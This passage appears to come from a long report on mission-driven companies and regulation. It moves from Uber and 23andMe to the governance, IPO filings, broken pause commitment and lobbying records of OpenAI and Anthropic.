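Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively unethical in a democracy. Every business expects others to respect its property, including its offices and bank accounts. Most of that property depends on law, since money and shares would not exist without it. Regulations are part of the same legal system, because they set the terms on which companies may use their property to compete. A company that breaks them to gain an advantage therefore denies its competitors the kind of legal protection it demands for itself.

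Hughes thinks businesses have a conclusive duty to obey a regulation when someone can reasonably defend the rule in good faith, the business could try to change it through a democratic process, and the business relies on substantial property rights of its own. A restaurant owner could rightly break a racial segregation law because nobody can reasonably defend one. Hughes seriously doubts that Philadelphia's taxi rules were fair, but still concludes that Uber was wrong to operate there illegally.

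One weakness in this argument is that some regulations exist mainly to protect the companies that lobbied for them, as Stigler would expect. Cities limited the number of taxis partly to keep fares up. It seems odd to say that Uber wronged taxi owners by taking away an advantage they should perhaps never have had. Hughes could answer that people reasonably disagree about which rules mainly protect companies, and that a company with billions of dollars at stake is a poor judge of this.

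Kang gives a more favourable account. Regulators in San Francisco ordered Uber to stop before most people had booked a ride on a phone. If Uber had obeyed, the public might never have learned what it was missing, and the taxi rules would have stayed an obscure matter between officials and taxi companies. By breaking the law, Uber let voters try the alternative and forced politicians to decide in public.

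Kang does not think the company should always win. The scooter companies Bird and Lime copied Uber's tactics, but many people disliked finding scooters all over the pavement, and cities were able to restrict the scooters. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents complained about noisy visitors and rising rents, and the city eventually enforced strict limits on short-term rentals.

This is a good argument for letting people try a new service, but a weaker one for Uber's methods. Investors subsidised the fares, so passengers did not learn what the service would cost once it had to make a profit. Uber also used a system called Greyball to identify officials and hide its cars from them, which is hard to defend as an invitation to public debate. In Austin, voters rejected the companies' position, and the companies then got the state to overrule them.

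Kang's argument also works best when the public can reverse a bad result. New York could restrict Airbnb after several years, but this did not compensate tenants who had already paid higher rents. If a company's product could cause a fatal accident or an epidemic, waiting for the public to learn from experience would be much harder to justify. The test areas that the Dutch parliament approved would have been a reasonable compromise, since people could have tried UberPop there legally.

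### Founders who took other paths

23andMe, which Anne Wojcicki and two others founded in 2006, sold genetic tests directly to the public. Its mission was to help people understand and benefit from the human genome. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, told the company and several rivals that their tests needed its approval.

23andMe applied for FDA approval in 2012 but kept selling its tests. That December it raised more than $50 million, cut its price to $99 and set a target of one million customers. In November 2013 the FDA complained in a warning letter that the company had stopped responding in May but had started a new advertising campaign. 23andMe then stopped selling health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry information.

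23andMe had many satisfied customers, but it could not easily use Uber's tactics. Most people take a genetic test once, so they have little to lose if the company stops selling it. Its regulator, the FDA, was also a national agency run by unelected officials. 23andMe went back to the FDA with evidence that its tests were accurate and that customers understood the results. The agency approved a test for one inherited disorder in 2015 and reports on the risk of ten diseases in 2017.

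23andMe's early rivals Navigenics and deCODE genetics did not last long enough to benefit from approval. Both had received similar letters in 2010. They sold themselves to larger companies in 2012, and their consumer tests disappeared. 23andMe had more money and could afford to wait, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2025 despite winning approval.

Sam Bankman-Fried appeared to welcome regulation. He said he had gone into finance to earn money for effective causes, and in 2019 he co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Investors valued it at $32 billion in early 2022. He testified before Congress, donated heavily to politicians and supported a Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator.

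The bill could have helped FTX against competitors. A centralised exchange with lawyers and a compliance department could register with the regulator much more easily than a decentralised one, which runs on software and may have no company behind it. Bankman-Fried's support for the bill was therefore weak evidence of a mission under the costly-support test.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after it emerged that billions of dollars in customers' money had gone to Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In messages to a Vox reporter that month, he dismissed his earlier praise for regulation as public relations and said that regulators made everything worse. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and the bill never passed. Broockman's advice to compare what someone tells different audiences would have been useful here, but the revealing messages came only after the collapse. He was also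 angry and in serious trouble when he wrote them, so they may not reflect what he had believed a year earlier.

Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled a majority of Facebook's votes, had less to fear from his investors. In March 2019 he published an article in The Washington Post calling for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted other countries to adopt privacy laws similar to the European Union's.

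Facebook already had to comply with the European law, so an American version would have cost it less than a company starting from nothing would have paid. Zuckerberg also made his call when stricter measures looked more likely. California had passed its own privacy law in 2018, after Facebook had given $200,000 to a campaign against the ballot initiative that prompted it. Three weeks before Zuckerberg's article, Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed breaking up Facebook, which was not among the four areas of regulation he called for. This looks like Cedar's strategy of supporting a mild law to avoid a strict one, although Zuckerberg may also have been tired of deciding by himself what billions of people could post.

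| Company | Stated mission | Growth pressure | Stance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cheaper, cleaner city transport | Venture money and a race with Lyft | Start first, then change the law | Won in Miami-Dade; closed UberPop in the Netherlands |
| Airbnb | A world where anyone can belong anywhere | Venture money and years of expected losses | Start first, then mobilise hosts and guests | Won San Francisco's 2015 vote; later faced strict limits in New York |
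| Tesla | Show that electric cars can beat petrol ones | Competition with much larger carmakers | Challenge dealer laws state by state | Won in several states; dealers blocked it in others |
| 23andMe | Help people benefit from the human genome | A target of one million customers | Sell first, then work with the regulator | Stopped selling health reports in 2013; won approvals from 2015 |
| FTX | Earn money to give away | Venture money and rival exchanges | Ask for federal rules | Bill failed; founder convicted of fraud |
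| Facebook | Bring the world closer together | Shareholders who expected advertising to keep growing | Ask for rules in four areas | No general federal privacy law in the next five years |

The missions in the table are poor predictors of the companies' stances on regulation. Tesla's founders wanted to replace petrol cars and Bankman-Fried said he wanted to give his money away, but each company's requests closely reflected its legal position. Companies that could not legally sell their product tried to get restrictions removed, and companies with an established business asked for rules they could accept. Growth pressure explains their haste better than their requests, since Uber and FTX both had impatient investors but took opposite approaches.

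### What famous cases can show

Six companies are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a random sample. People study Uber because it became enormous. Suppose 100 start-ups defy a law, and ten succeed while the rest close. If researchers write about all ten successes and the five most spectacular failures, two-thirds of the published cases will be successes, although the real success rate is 10%. A founder who read those cases would greatly overestimate the chance of growing too large for regulators to ban.

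This *survivorship bias* can also make a tactic look more effective than it is. Suppose every successful company mobilised its customers, but so did most of the 90 that closed. Pelzer and colleagues chose the Dutch dispute partly because earlier research had focused on successes. Paik and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including cities that banned ride-hailing as well as cities that accepted it, but they still study an industry whose leading companies survived.

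The cases are more useful for testing claims that something always happens. Austin alone disproves the claim that voters always punish a city that drives Uber away. A case can also show how one event led to another, as in Miami-Dade, where commissioners changed course within days of Uber's email.

The founder's part is harder to isolate. Kalanick set Uber's aggressive tone, but a hired manager argued its case in the Netherlands, and Lyft broke similar laws under different founders. In a 2018 review on the legal site Jotwell, Omari Simmons responds to Pollman and Barry's article by asking whether companies that defy regulators also tend to have weak internal controls. Simmons notes that a sexual harassment scandal contributed to Kalanick's dismissal. Even if Uber clearly became more cooperative after Kalanick left in 2017, that would not prove his personality had driven its earlier approach,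 because by then the company was legal in many more places and had less reason to break the law.

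## Company filings and court records on the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic

A former lobbyist leaked Uber's internal messages, while OpenAI's became public largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company, sued his fellow founders. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's original purpose, and the dispute brought out years of emails and private notes. Anthropic's seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, have not had to disclose their private notes, but they did have to describe their company in detail before selling its shares.

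How much these records reveal about motive depends on who wrote them and for whom. Lawyers write a charter to last, so they leave room for later directors to change course. For example, OpenAI said in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it would seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". A US charity must also describe its mission in its annual tax return. These returns show when the description changed, though whoever fills in the form may just copy last year's answer.

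A prospectus describes a company to people who might buy its shares. Investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission, which makes its figures more reliable than those in a press release. Lawyers also have reason to list every danger they can think of, to protect the company from such suits. Anthropic devoted 93 pages to risks and SpaceX 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The extra pages may reflect the founders' fears or the lawyers' caution. They may also help sales, since Anthropic tries to win business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

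Private notes are usually more candid, but lawyers choose which ones to quote, and readers already know what happened later. A founder who wrote in 2017 that he wanted to be a billionaire looks greedy if he became one, but many other people probably wrote the same thing that year in notes that nobody has subpoenaed.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said it would share its research and try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Within a month, Sutskever told the others by email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything was a good way to recruit people in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

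For these two founders, openness was partly a hiring strategy from the start, so OpenAI's later secrecy is poor evidence that money corrupted an earlier ideal.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. That September, Brockman and Sutskever told him in an email that his terms could give him absolute control over *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

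In his 2017 journal, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken such lines out of context, because Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk had said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

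Neither idealism nor greed alone explains these records. Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms because they feared one man would control a dangerous technology, and they risked losing his money by saying so. But the refusal also left control, and eventually a great deal of wealth, with the people who refused. Their mission and their interests both favored refusing, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

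Growth pressure appears in the emails well before OpenAI had a product to sell. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk warned the others that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year to compete with Google.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He asked the court to remove both men and to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. OpenAI replied that he wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. In May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

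Because the verdict was that Musk sued too late, the court never decided whether the founders had broken a promise. The verdict neither clears OpenAI nor supports Musk's account. On appeal, Musk would first have to overcome the finding about the deadline.

### How OpenAI's structure changed

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

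The next year OpenAI created a *capped-profit* company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money but limited how much each investor could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

A cap that high did little to reduce growth pressure. The hypothetical venture fund described earlier needed its best company to return 41.5 times its investment, which is less than half of OpenAI's limit. The cap would have limited investors' returns if OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in history, but it gave them no reason to want slower growth before then.

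The wording of OpenAI's mission changed along with its structure.

| Document | Stated mission | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 tax return | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need for a financial return | Includes a wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Adds the promise to help a rival that is close to AGI |
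| 2018 tax return | Much the same as in 2016 | Omits the wish to share openly |
| 2023 tax return | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need for a financial return | Includes the word "safely" |
| 2024 tax return | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Omits "safely" and the freedom from financial return |

The removal of "safely", which critics noticed, is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims had changed, because the 2024 wording matches a sentence that had been in its charter since 2018. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because OpenAI was by then reorganising itself to suit investors who expected a return. Removing the phrase may also have made the tax filing more accurate.

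In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tested their power under the original structure by firing Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they could dismiss him without considering the effect on the company's value, which was more than $80 billion. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and staff who owned valuable equity. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

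The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, a founder, but could not make anyone work for his replacement. The 2019 reorganisation had allowed OpenAI to offer staff equity, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back. Many of them may also have liked him or thought the board had behaved badly. The directors complained about his lack of candour rather than a dangerous product, so the episode was not simply a conflict between safety and profit.

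### What two attorneys general required

A charity can't simply hand its assets to investors, and state attorneys general enforce this rule. OpenAI could turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, did not object. In December 2024 it proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

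The reorganisation took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares but kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

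This is a clear governance outcome, and officials seem to deserve much of the credit for it. OpenAI's mission mattered less obviously, because the founders had chosen to pursue it through a charity in 2015, which gave two states the legal standing to bargain with them a decade later. The attorneys general would have had far less legal leverage over an ordinary company with the same stated mission.

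The terms will restrain OpenAI only if the foundation uses its powers. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling decisions they had helped make.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before OpenAI became one. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, explains why the form might matter. Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's offer to buy the company, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it, because he offered far more than their advisers thought it was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than the price.

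Delaware law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give the public. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the different interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model can't sue on this ground. Shareholders are therefore best placed to enforce the mission, even though it might reduce their profits.

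Anthropic added two more protections. The first is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Straits Times. The second is a special share that Anthropic's founders hold jointly and that carries 50.1% of most shareholder votes.

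The trust's majority on Anthropic's seven-member board depends on a seat it does not fully control. The trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Boston 25 News says the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on that committee. Most listed companies would need independent directors on it, but Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by one holder, as KSL reports.

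Suppose the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagreed. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss him themselves. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote to dismiss him, but dismissal takes four votes. Three of the other directors would have been elected in a vote where the founders have a majority, and the committee could protect the seventh. The trustees would have to persuade at least one of those four.

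thezvi, in the same close reading of the prospectus cited earlier, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get special shares that vote on a few important matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi also thinks the trustees look like people chosen to ensure good governance in general, not AI safety in particular.

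During the week of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer was reassuring for anyone worried about suddenly losing an investment, but much less so for anyone hoping that the trust could remove a chief executive who had stopped caring about safety.

The founders' special vote begins to expire once fewer than three of them, or their successors, remain in the group that controls it. A founder can lose a place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or a similar cause. Fortune reports that the vote ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders, while the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* gives about three years. The Straits Times mentions only a transition period, which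 may partly explain the difference.

After the vote expires, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once. The trust would then have the most say over the board. Until then, Anthropic's mission depends mainly on seven people continuing to believe in it and agree with each other.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. It expected to raise more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders also sold more than 23 million of their own shares. If they sold equal amounts, each received about $280 million, roughly 1.5% of what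 each still holds.

BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025. Revenue then reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and the notes became more expensive on paper as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million, according to the Los Angeles Times. BusinessToday wrongly attributes the net loss mainly to computing.

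The commitments to buy computing power are better evidence of growth pressure, but the highest press count of them is nearly twice the lowest. The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) gives close to $800 billion over ten years, and Anews gives $895.4 billion. The lower figures seem to cover mostly agreements to rent computing power, while the higher ones add data centres and leases, some of which run until 2045.

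The largest contract is with SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission for money, and through SpaceX he is now one of the main suppliers to Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that says it has kept to its own mission.

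About $70 billion of the total falls due within a year. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would take in $68 billion in that time, slightly less than it owes for computing, before paying any employees. It has plenty of cash to cover the gap for a while. But the founders have signed contracts that make sense only if the company keeps growing quickly, and so have created some of the growth pressure they now have to resist.

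Anthropic presents regulation to investors mainly as a danger. It warns that a serious accident involving any company's AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". It also warns that its own support for regulation could hurt its business, because officials who dislike its views might open investigations, enforce rules selectively, refuse it government contracts or deny visas to its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The US Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in some offensive operations.

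Under the costly-support test, the threat of retaliation makes Anthropic's public positions somewhat better evidence of conviction, because a company that cared only about profit would have had a reason to keep quiet. However, any harm to the company is hard to measure, and Anthropic may have gained customers and recruits by taking those positions.

Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed training a new model for more than a month to better protect it against theft. It warned that such measures could help competitors catch up. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development in which he announced a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats the two delays as one, which Anthropic described first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership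 on safety.

The post also notes that outsiders can't check the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new products on time throughout. Its writer still believes Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to a lawsuit. A six-week delay is also small compared with the company's commitments. If all the SpaceX capacity sat idle for that long, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion, much of which it could avoid by using the capacity to serve customers.

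Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times' count, to refer to its aim of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. It also tells investors that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This disclaimer makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that the company guaranteed anything. It doesn't show that the founders have doubts, because lawyers would insist on one for almost any ambitious goal.

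### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set conditions for developing and releasing powerful models and committed the company to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in February 2026 the company replaced this firmer commitment with goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

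Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others raced on. Holden Karnofsky, who joined after the company made the promise and pushed for the change, thought such specific commitments had been a mistake from the beginning.

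Anthropic also reviewed the old policy and found that it had strengthened the company's own safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, which lawmakers in California and New York later drew on. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but still considers the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the old policy. For example, a researcher might have turned down a job at OpenAI because of it, or an official might have decided that a law could wait.

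Both conviction and growth pressure could explain the decision. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but concedes that the dates do not prove a connection. Kaplan's argument is also incomplete, because a lone pause would already have let rivals move ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Perhaps its founders had expected competitors or governments to follow and gave up hope when they did not, or perhaps keeping the promise had become too expensive. Internal forecasts from 2023 and 2025 would help to distinguish between these explanations, as the founders' emails did for OpenAI.

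On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who usually want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's abandoned promise to pause.

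In his remarks on the listing the next day, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. This pledge goes further than what the company had told investors a few weeks earlier, when it treated slowing frontier AI development as a job for the whole industry. Broockman's comparison of audiences gives a mixed result here, because Anthropic described broadly the same danger to investors and the public but made the public a much less conditional promise.

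Amodei had answered a similar criticism more fully in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed decisions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's mission, including its computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research and the end of the pause commitment. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as refusing to sell to companies based in China, filtering out dangerous biology and delaying a model called Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists seem broadly accurate, so counting their items would do little to settle whether Anthropic's decisions fit its mission.

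### Whether a mission can last at the frontier

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) offers a theory of how a company can lose its mission even if most of its owners care about it, a process it calls *amoral drift*. Suppose a company with safety rules has 1,000 shareholders, each with one share worth $80. A bidder who plans to abandon the rules offers $90 a share. Each shareholder would give up the extra $10 to keep the rules, but knows that one share will hardly affect the result. So they all sell, and the bidder abandons the rules.

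*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) applies the idea to AI companies with unusual structures. A bidder can't buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic in the ordinary way, but AI companies depend on large investors and scarce researchers, who can push them towards profit without a vote. The week of Altman's dismissal fits this account well. An employee who stayed loyal to the board would have changed little alone, and could have lost a great deal of money if the company collapsed.

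Anthropic's founders have better protection against a takeover than the shareholders in the example, since they control the deciding vote and have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Neither the vote nor the pledge protects them from losing staff or computing power. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers whether Anthropic's managers, customers, computing suppliers, public shareholders or trust could now stop the company's next training run, and concludes that none of them is in a position to do so.

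Giving a mission's self-appointed guardians more power creates a different risk, that they will interpret the mission in ways nobody else agreed to. Legal scholars have called this "Ben & Jerry's risk." When Unilever bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board that chooses its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever arranged for sales to continue, and the board sued Unilever. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, and "the benefit of humanity" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

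A more pessimistic argument is that only companies that put profit first can stay at the frontier. This could happen without any founder changing their mind. Suppose ten companies reach the frontier, and five of them always pause when a model looks dangerous. If each pause carries a 30% chance of falling behind for good, a company that pauses three times has about a 34% chance of keeping its place. On average, fewer than two of the five cautious companies would remain, alongside all five of the others. An observer might wrongly conclude that success had corrupted the industry, when in fact most of the cautious companies had fallen behind.

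This argument assumes that caution always loses a company business. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue while advertising its caution, which suggests some customers will pay for caution. But a profit-maximising company would also choose caution that attracts customers. The argument is strongest when safety would require something no customer wants, such as releasing a better model six months late.

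The founders respond that a company has to be at the frontier to have any influence. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 visit to Anthropic, whose leaders already believed that they could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models themselves. For instance, researchers can't study how a powerful model deceives people without having one.

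Amodei also argues that good practices spread through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety policies, which is some evidence for this, although copying a policy that Anthropic later weakened required little of them.

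thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's progress encourages its rivals to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. A company could also set a good example from second place. The founders' argument does have a convenient feature: it gives a sincere founder and an ambitious one the same reason to raise more money and build a better model. It could justify almost any amount of growth unless the founders say in advance what would make them stop, and the 2023 promise to pause had come closest to doing that.

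Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the best evidence that the company will sometimes accept a loss. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, so Anthropic gave only a limited group access to it. According to Amodei, the company held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. A company that cared only about profit would have been reluctant to do that, though it might also have feared the lawsuits and regulation that would follow if criminals used Mythos to attack a hospital.

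## What AI companies said about regulation and what they asked of lawmakers

Anthropic could delay Mythos without anyone's permission, but an AI company has to ask others to change a law. Its letters and testimony let us compare what it asked for in different years and from different audiences.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for AI regulation. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would have to test these models before release, partly with outside help, and publish the results. At the hearing, he also suggested creating a federal agency that could revoke licences.

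Getting a licence would have taken OpenAI time and money, but it would have been a bigger obstacle for a newcomer with no testing staff. Under the costly-support test, the licensing proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI was acting on its mission.

OpenAI also lobbied on a pending bill in Europe, the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. According to documents that Perrigo (2023) obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, the company sent officials a white paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted to be able to make quick safety updates to a model without waiting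 for an official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a separate category with lighter duties. Sarah Chander, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper affected the outcome. Negotiators later required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do more, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

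The white paper and Altman's testimony are weak evidence of hypocrisy, because OpenAI could have changed its mind in the eight months between them. The two requests are also compatible, since GPT-3 was probably far below any sensible threshold for a licence. Altman's behaviour in May 2023, the month he testified, is harder to excuse. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. He was favouring a licence that Congress might never take up while resisting a law that was about to affect products OpenAI was already selling.

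When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be disastrous. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduces Altman's answer as a rejection of any requirement that companies vet their systems before release, but Cruz asked only about government approval. The answer is still hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 proposal, because a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval.

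When asked later in the hearing whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but had grown more afraid of it going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He may well have meant it, since Chinese models had improved a lot by then and he told the senators that the American lead was not huge. But his audience had also changed. Fortune (2025) points out that lawmakers had focused on safety in 2023, whereas the 2025 hearing was about beating China, and a call for licensing would have pleased few people in the majority.

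The harm from delay explains this change better than the simplest version of the theory that companies seek regulation to raise rivals' costs. A company that releases new models often and has promised investors rapid growth loses more from each month spent waiting for government approval. Under the rivals' costs theory, OpenAI should have wanted a barrier against newcomers more in 2025 than before, because it had become a much bigger company, with more than 500 million weekly users.

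OpenAI's mission stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) described the mission almost exactly as he had two years earlier.

### California's two bills

The AI companies' most revealing requests concerned two California bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed the second, a narrower bill called SB 53.

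| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, and anyone who spent $10 million or more adapting one | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Duties before release | Write a safety plan, assess risks and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model |
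| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million for each violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

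Large developers would have borne most of the cost of either bill, but the possible penalties differed greatly. If a company had spent $500 million on computing to train a model, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost it $50 million under SB 1047. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in early 2026.

Anthropic took the most detailed position on SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. He dropped a planned new regulator, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

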